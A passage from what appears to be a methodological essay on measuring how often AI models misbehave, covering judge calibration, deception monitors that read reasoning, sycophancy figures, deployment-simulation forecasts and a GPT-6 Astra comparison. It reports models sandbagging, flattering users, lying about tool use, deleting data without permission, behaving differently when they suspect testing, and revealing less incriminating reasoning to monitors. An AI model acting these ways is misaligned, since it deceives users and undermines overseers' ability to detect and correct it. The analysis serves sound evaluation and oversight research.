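The mathematics questions are more worrying because the same check looked reassuring. With Gemma 4 as the judge, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.14 to +0.08. The true difference in accuracy between the models was +0.3 points, but shared calibration estimated it at −5.7 points (interval −10.6 to −1.0). Separate PPI++ calibration estimated it at −0.8 points (interval −8.3 to +6.0).

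Putting Fiedler's estimates into the error formula explains most of this result. The judge's sensitivity was 4.1 points lower for Gemma 3 and its specificity was 1.1 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they would produce an error of about −4.9 points. A difference whose interval includes zero can therefore still be large enough to create a false gap.

Checking J alone can also miss differences in sensitivity or specificity. On engineering questions judged by Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to +0.04), but specificity was 15.9 points lower for Gemma 3 (interval −24.5 to −7.3). Shared calibration turned a true difference of +1.2 points into an estimate of +20.8. Developers should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

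These models answered about 30 to 75% of the questions correctly, whereas misbehaviour in production is usually rare, so the size of the errors in Fiedler does not apply directly to production.

### OpenAI's deception monitor

Readers can sometimes tell from a published flag rate that error rates did not transfer. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a monitor that reads a model's private reasoning to detect replies that misrepresent what the model thought or did, which it calls deception. On conversations representative of production, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but did not report what share were deceptive.

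The proportion of deceptive conversations in the dataset determines the false positive rate. If the dataset contained 500 deceptive and 500 honest conversations, the monitor would catch 420 of the deceptive ones and, at 81% precision, also flag about 99 honest ones, for a false positive rate of about 20%. Such a monitor would flag about 20% of production traffic even if none of it were deceptive, but it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses. Either far fewer than half of the conversations in the dataset were deceptive, or the monitor had a far lower false positive rate in production.

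The next table gives the corrected rates for several possible mixes. These rates are calculated from OpenAI's published percentages, not reported by OpenAI, and assume that the monitor's error rates were the same in production as on the internal dataset.

| Deceptive share of the internal dataset | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, GPT-5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
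| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | −0.1% |
| 50% | 19.7% | −23% | −27% |

The error rates could have transferred to production only if less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive. A dataset assembled to test a monitor would probably contain more than that, so the false positive rate was probably lower in production. The monitor wasn't necessarily bad, but we can't infer much from its published precision about how many of the production flags were correct.

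The difference between the two models is more robust than either rate. If the monitor had the same error rates on both models and its recall was 84%, GPT-5's true rate was 3.2 to 3.3 points lower than o3's, whatever the false positive rate. The ratio is much less certain, since the o3 rate is 2.6 times the GPT-5 rate in the top row and 3.5 times in the next.

The assumption that error rates are equal on both models is doubtful. In a section added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's on average across a set of tests. The measure combines sensitivity and specificity, so it does not show which way the comparison is biased. Higher sensitivity on GPT-5 would make the raw figures understate its improvement, while fewer false alarms would make them overstate it.

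The same question arises with later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deception in 7.7% of production traffic for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2, again based on monitors that read the models' reasoning. The section on deception gives no new precision or recall figures.

OpenAI later tested how well GPT-5, acting as a monitor, could detect various properties of GPT-5.2's behaviour. The monitor missed many more cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) than it had with GPT-5, and raised many more false alarms in tests of whether a memory had influenced an answer. On inspection, the sandbagging misses seemed genuine, but many of the false alarms probably came from a mismatch with how another grader had labelled the answers. GPT-5.2 wrote less reasoning than GPT-5 in both groups of tests, which may have left the monitor with less evidence.

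These tests show that a monitor's error rates can change when only the monitored model changes, though they do not measure the deception monitor's errors in production. A change in error rates could explain the small drop from 2.1% for GPT-5 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. If the true rate had stayed at 2.0%, with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a fall in sensitivity from 84% to about 59% would be enough. Under the same assumptions, explaining the much larger drop from GPT-5.1 would require sensitivity to fall to about 14%, which is much less plausible.

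### Checking whether error rates can be shared

Before sharing error rates, the developer should compare them directly:

1. Draw a small random sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each population, and give every transcript a reference grade.
2. Run the same version of the instrument on both samples, and estimate sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each population.
3. Calculate the differences with 95% intervals, taking the selection probabilities into account.
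4. Put both ends of the intervals for sensitivity and specificity into the error formula, and see whether the conclusion about the behaviour gap would change.
5. If it would, or if the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, calibrate the populations separately.

The fourth step prevents a small, imprecise sample from passing the check merely because its intervals are wide.

In the worked example, the classifier had a sensitivity of 60.3% and a specificity of 99.9% on the production sample. Suppose the developer also runs it on evaluation transcripts with reference grades, and it flags 42 of 50 cases and 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts, giving a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 99.0%. Youden's J is 0.83 in the evaluation and 0.60 in production, a difference of −0.23 with an interval from about −0.38 to −0.07. Because the interval excludes zero, the developer should not use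 the error rates from one population to correct results from the other.

Applying the evaluation sample's error rates to production would give a plausible-looking corrected production rate of 0.36%, instead of the 1.99% obtained from production's own sample. The corrected evaluation rate was 1.06%, so the behaviour would seem about a third as common in production as in the tests, when it is nearly twice as common.

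Borrowed error rates can bias the corrected rate even when J is the same in both populations. If sensitivity were one percentage point higher in production and specificity one point lower, J would not change. But with the production classifier and a true rate of 2%, using the borrowed error rates would still raise the corrected rate to about 3.7%.

### Repeating the check

A successful validation applies only to the combination of instrument, monitored model and traffic that was tested. Williams and colleagues, for example, reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards. That earlier validation supports the new measurements only to the extent that the graders' error rates have stayed the same.

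The work required depends on what has changed. Replacing the grader does not require new reference grades. As Fiedler notes, the developer can run the new grader on the existing calibration samples, because the correct answers have not changed. The original selection probabilities still apply. But if the new grader misses cases that the old one flagged, the estimate of its sensitivity may be less precise, because reviewers graded those cases at a different rate.

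A new monitored model requires new transcripts and grades, because the old samples contain none of its replies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pairing of judge and model separately. Judges tend to inflate the scores of less accurate models and underrate models more accurate than themselves, so upgrading the monitored model can change a judge's errors even if the task stays the same.

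Changes in traffic, such as a new group of users, are harder to notice. The safest approach is to grade a small random sample at regular intervals and an extra one after any known change. The developer should keep the samples separate by date, because pooling them would average the old error rates with the new ones.

### The cost of separate calibration

Two calibration samples need not require more grades than one, because the developer can divide the same number of grades between the populations. Fiedler's PPI++ results in the biology table, and those for mathematics, used half as many labels from each model, and so about the same total as shared calibration. With Mistral Large as the judge, the PPI++ interval for mathematics was 14.3 points wide and included the true difference, while the shared calibration interval was 12.6 points wide and excluded it.

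Shared calibration also saves less grading than it seems to, because the developer needs reference grades from both populations to check whether sharing is justified. It saves grading only if the check succeeds and the developer reuses the error rates in later comparisons where little has changed.

The objection is stronger for rare behaviours. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 calibration labels can give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, in an example with an observed rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. An interval of that width would be useless for a behaviour that occurs in 2% of transcripts, and finding enough missed cases in production may take thousands of grades.

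A compromise that needs fewer production grades is to measure precision in production and take only the sensitivity from the evaluation. Measuring precision requires grading only flagged transcripts, and those grades are enough to remove the false alarms from the estimate. In the worked example, reviewers confirmed 92.4% of the production flags, so correctly flagged cases make up 1.20% of traffic. Dividing by the evaluation's sensitivity of 84% gives a corrected rate of 1.43%. This is still too low, but it is much closer to 1.99% than the 0.36% obtained by taking both error rates from the evaluation, and it requires 500 production grades instead of 2,500. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so 1.20% is a lower limit on the production rate, apart from sampling error in the flags and grades.

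### When nobody can grade production transcripts

If privacy rules prevent any grading of production transcripts, the developer can still make the borrowed data more representative. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) found that weighting a validation sample to resemble the target population can reduce the bias in a comparison. For transcripts, the developer could measure error rates separately for short and long conversations, correct the production rate within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of production conversations. This adjusts only for differences the developer has recorded, and it fails if the evaluation contains no long conversations.

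The developer should then test how wrong the borrowed error rates would have to be to change the conclusion. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (2026) does this with a single number that describes how much the odds of misclassification differ between the validation data and the main study. Researchers vary this number and recalculate the result each time.

In the worked example, correcting the production figures with the evaluation's error rates, including a false positive rate of 1.0%, made the behaviour look rarer in production than in the evaluation. With sensitivity held at 84%, that conclusion reverses if the false positive rate in production is below about 0.41%. Harmless production traffic could easily differ from harmless tests by that much, so the developer should report that the direction of the gap is unknown.

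## Judging a published comparison

Readers of a published comparison usually can't double-grade anything, because developers rarely release the transcripts. But they can check how the developer arrived at the two figures. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Do both figures count the same behaviour, with the same severity threshold?
2. Do both use the same unit, such as replies, conversations or users?
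3. Does the developer report the instrument's error rates separately for tests and production?
4. Did anyone grade a random sample of the transcripts that the instrument left unflagged?
5. If the figures are reductions, do they start from the same earlier model?
6. Did the grader stay the same throughout?

The table answers these questions for three comparisons by OpenAI, as far as its publications allow.

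| | GPT-5 sycophancy | Sensitive conversations | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same definition | Unclear | Only in part | Yes |
| Same unit | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Error rates for each population | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Misses sampled | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shared baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grader unchanged | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

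Without separate error rates, a reader can't correct any of the three comparisons, but can still work out which conclusions would hold under plausible error rates.

### Sycophancy in GPT-5

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with the latest version of GPT-4o in two ways. The first was an offline evaluation on a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could provoke a bad reply. The sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. The second used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, which give different users different models over the same period. The prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

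This agreement is good evidence that measured sycophancy fell substantially, because both reductions are relative to the same model and an A/B test keeps changes in traffic over time from being mistaken for changes in the model. The agreement is weaker evidence that the evaluation measures sycophancy accurately.

OpenAI published the percentage fall in live traffic but not the prevalence itself, so the figures do not give a behaviour gap. For example, a fall from 14.5% to 4.5% and a fall from 0.145% to 0.045% are both reductions of 69%.

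The two measurements may also be of different quantities. OpenAI describes scoring replies by their level of sycophancy, so 0.145 could be an average severity rather than a share of replies. A model that stopped giving its most extreme replies but flattered users just as often would have a lower average severity at the same prevalence.

Similar measured reductions can correspond to different true reductions, even if both figures are shares of flagged replies. If the offline grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies from each model and has the same sensitivity for both, removing those false alarms changes the 64% reduction to about 81%. The live measurement would need its own correction, which could be larger or smaller.

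A more serious problem is that OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The model might have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. If the same scorer or a similar one produced the published figures, it would then miss a larger share of GPT-5's sycophancy than of GPT-4o's. For example, if true sycophancy fell by 40% while the scorer's sensitivity fell from 80% to 48%, the observed reduction would be 64%, assuming no false alarms. The same error could affect the live-traffic measurement, in which case both results would overstate the improvement even though they agreed.

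*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises a related objection to Anthropic's assessments, that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. For sycophancy, the most useful extra evidence would be reference grades for random samples of both models' replies in the A/B test, including replies that the scorer passed.

### ChatGPT in sensitive conversations

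In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an update to ChatGPT's default model that changed how it responds to users in distress. OpenAI measured the improvement in production, with clinicians, and with an automated evaluation. All percentages below refer to undesired responses, which are those that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines.

| | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
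|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall in production | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Responses the clinicians graded | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Automated evaluation, before and after | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% | 50% to 3% |
| Fall in the automated evaluation | 89% | 61% | 94% |

All nine measurements show a reduction, which makes it very likely that the model improved. The sizes of the reductions are much harder to compare. For mental health and emotional reliance, the automated evaluation shows the largest fall, but for self-harm the fall in production is slightly larger. So no single conversion factor could turn the evaluation results into production results.

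The baseline for the production and automated figures is the August 15 version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model, the clinicians would find a smaller improvement even with perfect grading.

Clinicians' errors alone probably don't explain the difference. Their rates of agreement suggest that each is right about 85% of the time, on the assumptions described earlier. If the true rate of undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, clinicians with that accuracy would record a fall from about 66% to 21%. That is a relative reduction of 69%, still far more than the 39% they found.

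The rest could be explained by GPT-4o doing better than the August version of GPT-5 on these conversations. If the true rate after the update was also 8% in the clinicians' sample, a true rate of about 27% for GPT-4o would produce the 39% reduction. That rate would be much better than the August version's. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's score on the automated mental health evaluation with these results, so readers can't check this explanation.

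OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the evaluations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. That makes the older model's score unusually low. A new model with the same overall failure rate but different weaknesses would do better on these cases because OpenAI did not choose them for that model's failures. Some of the fall from 73% to 8% could therefore come from how OpenAI selected the conversations.

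The production cases may also have changed. OpenAI had started routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the updated model may have received a different mix of conversations. OpenAI also attributes the fall in undesired self-harm responses to both the improved model and additional safeguards. An evaluation of the model alone would not measure the effect of those safeguards.

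The addendum's self-harm scores do not match those in the announcement. The announcement gives the August model a compliance rate of 77%, while the addendum gives the same model 87.4% on conversations about self-harm intent and 80.5% on requests for instructions. Both scores are above 77%, so no average of them can equal it, and the announcement must refer to a different test or standard. A likely reason is that the announcement measures compliance with desired behaviour, while the addendum checks only whether a response contains disallowed content. On the addendum's measures, failures fell by 47% and 44%, compared with 61% in the announcement.

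In the announcement, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures use different units and definitions, so their ratio would be meaningless.

**False positives in production.** OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. These could explain why undesired mental health responses fell less in production than in the automated evaluation. Suppose the true fall in production was 89%, as in the evaluation, and false positives made up 27% of the undesired responses counted before the update. If the number of false positives stayed the same afterwards, the observed fall would be 65%, and about 77% of the remaining count would be false positives.

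This shows that a modest number of false alarms would be enough to make equal reductions look very different, not that the true reductions were equal. Readers could tell whether they were only if OpenAI published the precision and the share of missed cases both before and after the update.

### Forecasting behaviour before release

The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues avoids most of these problems because the same graders, with the same prompts, score both simulated and real conversations. The team forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it write the next reply in conversations that users had with an older model. After release, the graders score the model's real replies.

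OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. According to the paper, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

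Across 60 forecasts, predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions have a correlation of 0.88 with the measured rates, compared with 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast.

**Predicting the direction of change.** A harder test is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging-prompt evaluations, which use production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These evaluations cover nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 changes over three releases.

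| | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Neither method did much better than guessing on small changes, but the simulation clearly did better on large ones. Three of the challenging prompts' six failures on large changes were ties, because no model produced any extremist content in that evaluation and the prompts therefore could not predict a direction. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

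The evaluation couldn't detect changes in extremist content, which is a weakness, so counting the ties as failures is reasonable. But only two other cases separate the methods, which is weak evidence that challenging prompts indicate the wrong direction of change. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of realistic prompts, because the simulation used the same graders as the production measurement, while the challenging-prompt scores came from system cards, where the grading may have differed.

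**The hypothesis that failed.** Before GPT-5.4's release, the team registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast its production rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. They scored each forecast with a standard measure of how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right:

loss = −[measured rate × log(forecast) + (1 − measured rate) × log(1 − forecast)]

The simulation had the lower (better) loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

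Three common behaviours decided the outcome, because this measure gives more weight to errors in common categories. The simulation did much worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It did much better on lying about tools. The differences in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out.

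The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, choosing those categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor in all of them. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

**Corrections after the results.** The team changed the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. During the analysis, the team found two mistakes. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and the rates estimated from challenging prompts contained a calculation error. The table shows the p-values at each stage.

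| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after changes to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so the researchers probably did not choose them to get a better result. But Williams and colleagues rightly say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, since they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The last forecasts also date from after the model's release, so they are not direct evidence of how well the finished method works before a release.

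OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast before the release that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the actual violation rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations, but the measured rate was 63 per 100,000. The April forecast was 37, so the changes to the simulation made the forecast worse for this category.

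The harassment results also show how much the choice of prompts affects a rate. On the challenging prompts, 21% of GPT-5.4's responses violated the policy, about 330 times the rate in production.

### Separating the sources of error

The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2 in production, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

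To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own production conversations in the simulation. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast ÷ production rate = prefix part × environment part

The prefix part is the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations divided by the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations. It measures how much the forecast changes because users sent the two models different prompts. The environment part is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations divided by the rate in GPT-5.4's real replies. It measures how much the simulation differs from production when the model and the kind of conversation are the same.

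The two parts can offset each other. For example, if different prompts doubled the forecast and an unrealistic environment halved it, the forecast would be correct by accident.

The environment part caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from production, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so differences in how tools worked would plausibly affect it more than most behaviors.

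### What a fixed grader settles

Using the same graders on both sides rules out differences in rubric, threshold, unit and grader version. A 21-fold forecast error therefore can't come from one side counting severe cases and the other counting minor ones, as it might in the sensitive conversations comparison.

However, a fixed grader can still have different error rates on simulated and real replies. The environment part includes any such difference, because it compares the graders' counts rather than the true rates. Even a tiny difference matters for rare behaviours. The simulation forecast 5.5 self-harm violations per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 3.7 in real replies. One extra false alarm per 55,000 simulated replies would explain the gap.

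Fabricated facts are worth a closer look. The forecast was 127 per 100,000, and the production rate was 322. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details causes false positives for this behaviour, and the removal affects the two sides differently. In the simulation, the model writes its reply after the details are removed, so it sees the altered conversation. In production, the model has already replied to the original, so false positives from mismatched details would raise only the production rate. This explanation is speculative, but double-grading flagged replies from both sides would test it with fairly little effort.

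A fixed grader also doesn't show how common a behaviour really is. If the graders missed half of all cases in both simulated and real conversations, the forecasts could be perfect, but the predicted and measured rates would both be half the true rate. Good forecasts therefore show that the simulation predicts what the graders will find in production, not that the graders are accurate.

### From evaluation scores to production rates

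Developers can also forecast production rates without double-grading or simulation, by looking at how evaluation scores have related to production rates in the past. Williams and colleagues did this with the challenging prompts, fitting a separate line for each kind of misbehaviour:

log(production rate) = slope × log(evaluation rate) + intercept

A slope of 1 means doubling the evaluation rate doubles the production rate. A slope of 0 means the evaluation rate does not help predict the production rate, and a negative slope means models with worse evaluation scores misbehave less in production. The team fitted each line to results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's evaluation score to forecast its production rate. They added half a case to each count because a rate of zero has no logarithm.

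This method allows evaluation and production to use different prompts, graders and thresholds. If the evaluation rate is always 300 times the production rate, the intercept absorbs the difference, and nobody needs to know how much of it comes from measurement error.

The results were poor for several categories. The slopes in the table are approximate and were calculated from the published rates. The last four columns show cases per 100,000 production replies.

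| | Slope | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast from fit | Forecast from simulation | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.8 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 0.2 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | −1.0 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

On the challenging prompts, the share of responses with disallowed sexual content rose from 3.9% for GPT-5.2 to 6.7% for GPT-5.4. This rise alone correctly predicts an increase in production. But among the three earlier models, higher evaluation rates happened to go with lower production rates, so the fit to those models predicted a large fall.

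For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures in the evaluation. The fit therefore extrapolated to a score far below any earlier one, and its forecast was about 16 times too low. The extremism line was even less meaningful because none of the earlier models had failed that evaluation, so the adjusted rates depended only on the number of prompts.

Three models are too few for this method, because a line has two unknowns and only one data point is left to show how well it fits. A 95% prediction interval would therefore have to extend 12.7 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual 1.96. Across the nine categories, the median error was a factor of about 1.9 for the fit and 1.5 for the simulation. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 was more accurate than either, with a median error of a factor of 1.4.

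With more releases and a stable relationship, the fit could forecast what a production grader will flag with little effort. But it is a poor substitute for double-grading when the aim is to measure a behaviour gap. If every model behaved better in tests than in production, the intercept would absorb that difference along with the graders' errors, and the forecasts could be accurate without anyone noticing that the tests underestimated bad behaviour in production.

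### GPT-6 Astra and later comparisons

Later in 2026, OpenAI used deployment simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is one of the better documented of that period because both models continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and the same monitor rated their work. The system card also includes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

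| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tried to get around a warning, test | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Misaligned outcome in workplace tasks, test | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same test with the default confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Severity 3 or higher, simulation | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |
| Severity 1 or 2, simulation | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |

Astra does better in every row, but the improvement is smaller in the simulation than in the tests. The 70% and 82% reductions are therefore a poor guide to how much less often Astra would misbehave in ordinary coding work. This difference doesn't prove that the tests exaggerate Astra's improvement, because the rows measure different behaviours.

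The severity 3 result comes from only 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30 to 69%.

Matching the tasks and the monitor removes many possible causes of a false difference, but the monitor may still miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. The monitor judges misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. If there are no false alarms, missed cases could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's sensitivity were less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, for example 42% instead of 90%. That seems unlikely for severe cases such as deleting data without permission, because the action itself is often incriminating. A smaller drop in sensitivity could easily explain part of the difference.

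Astra also wrote more often than the other model that it might be in a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model wrote this, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This makes it less likely that stated awareness of being tested explains the difference, but unstated awareness could still have an effect.

The simulation was also not quite realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to judge which continuation was real, picked Astra's simulated one over the original 42.6% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time. Because both sets of results are simulated, the comparison predicts how the models would differ in use but does not test that prediction against real use.

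In its summary of the alignment assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 on an automated audit and reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of misbehaviour. The audit ranking and the description of rare cases aren't on the same scale, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the audit predicted the model's behaviour in real use.

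OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a more direct comparison. Some models often reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored, and these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable evaluation cases. This surprised OpenAI, because one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the evaluation still tended to do better in production, so the evaluation remained useful for ranking them.

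OpenAI suggests that the gap can be partly explained by what a model believes an evaluation is testing. A production monitor that is less sensitive than the evaluation grader could produce a gap in the same direction. If a model ignored 19% of warnings in both settings, but the production monitor caught only 70% of those cases, the model would appear to ignore 13% in production. Reference grades for a random sample of unflagged transcripts from each setting would help distinguish the two explanations.
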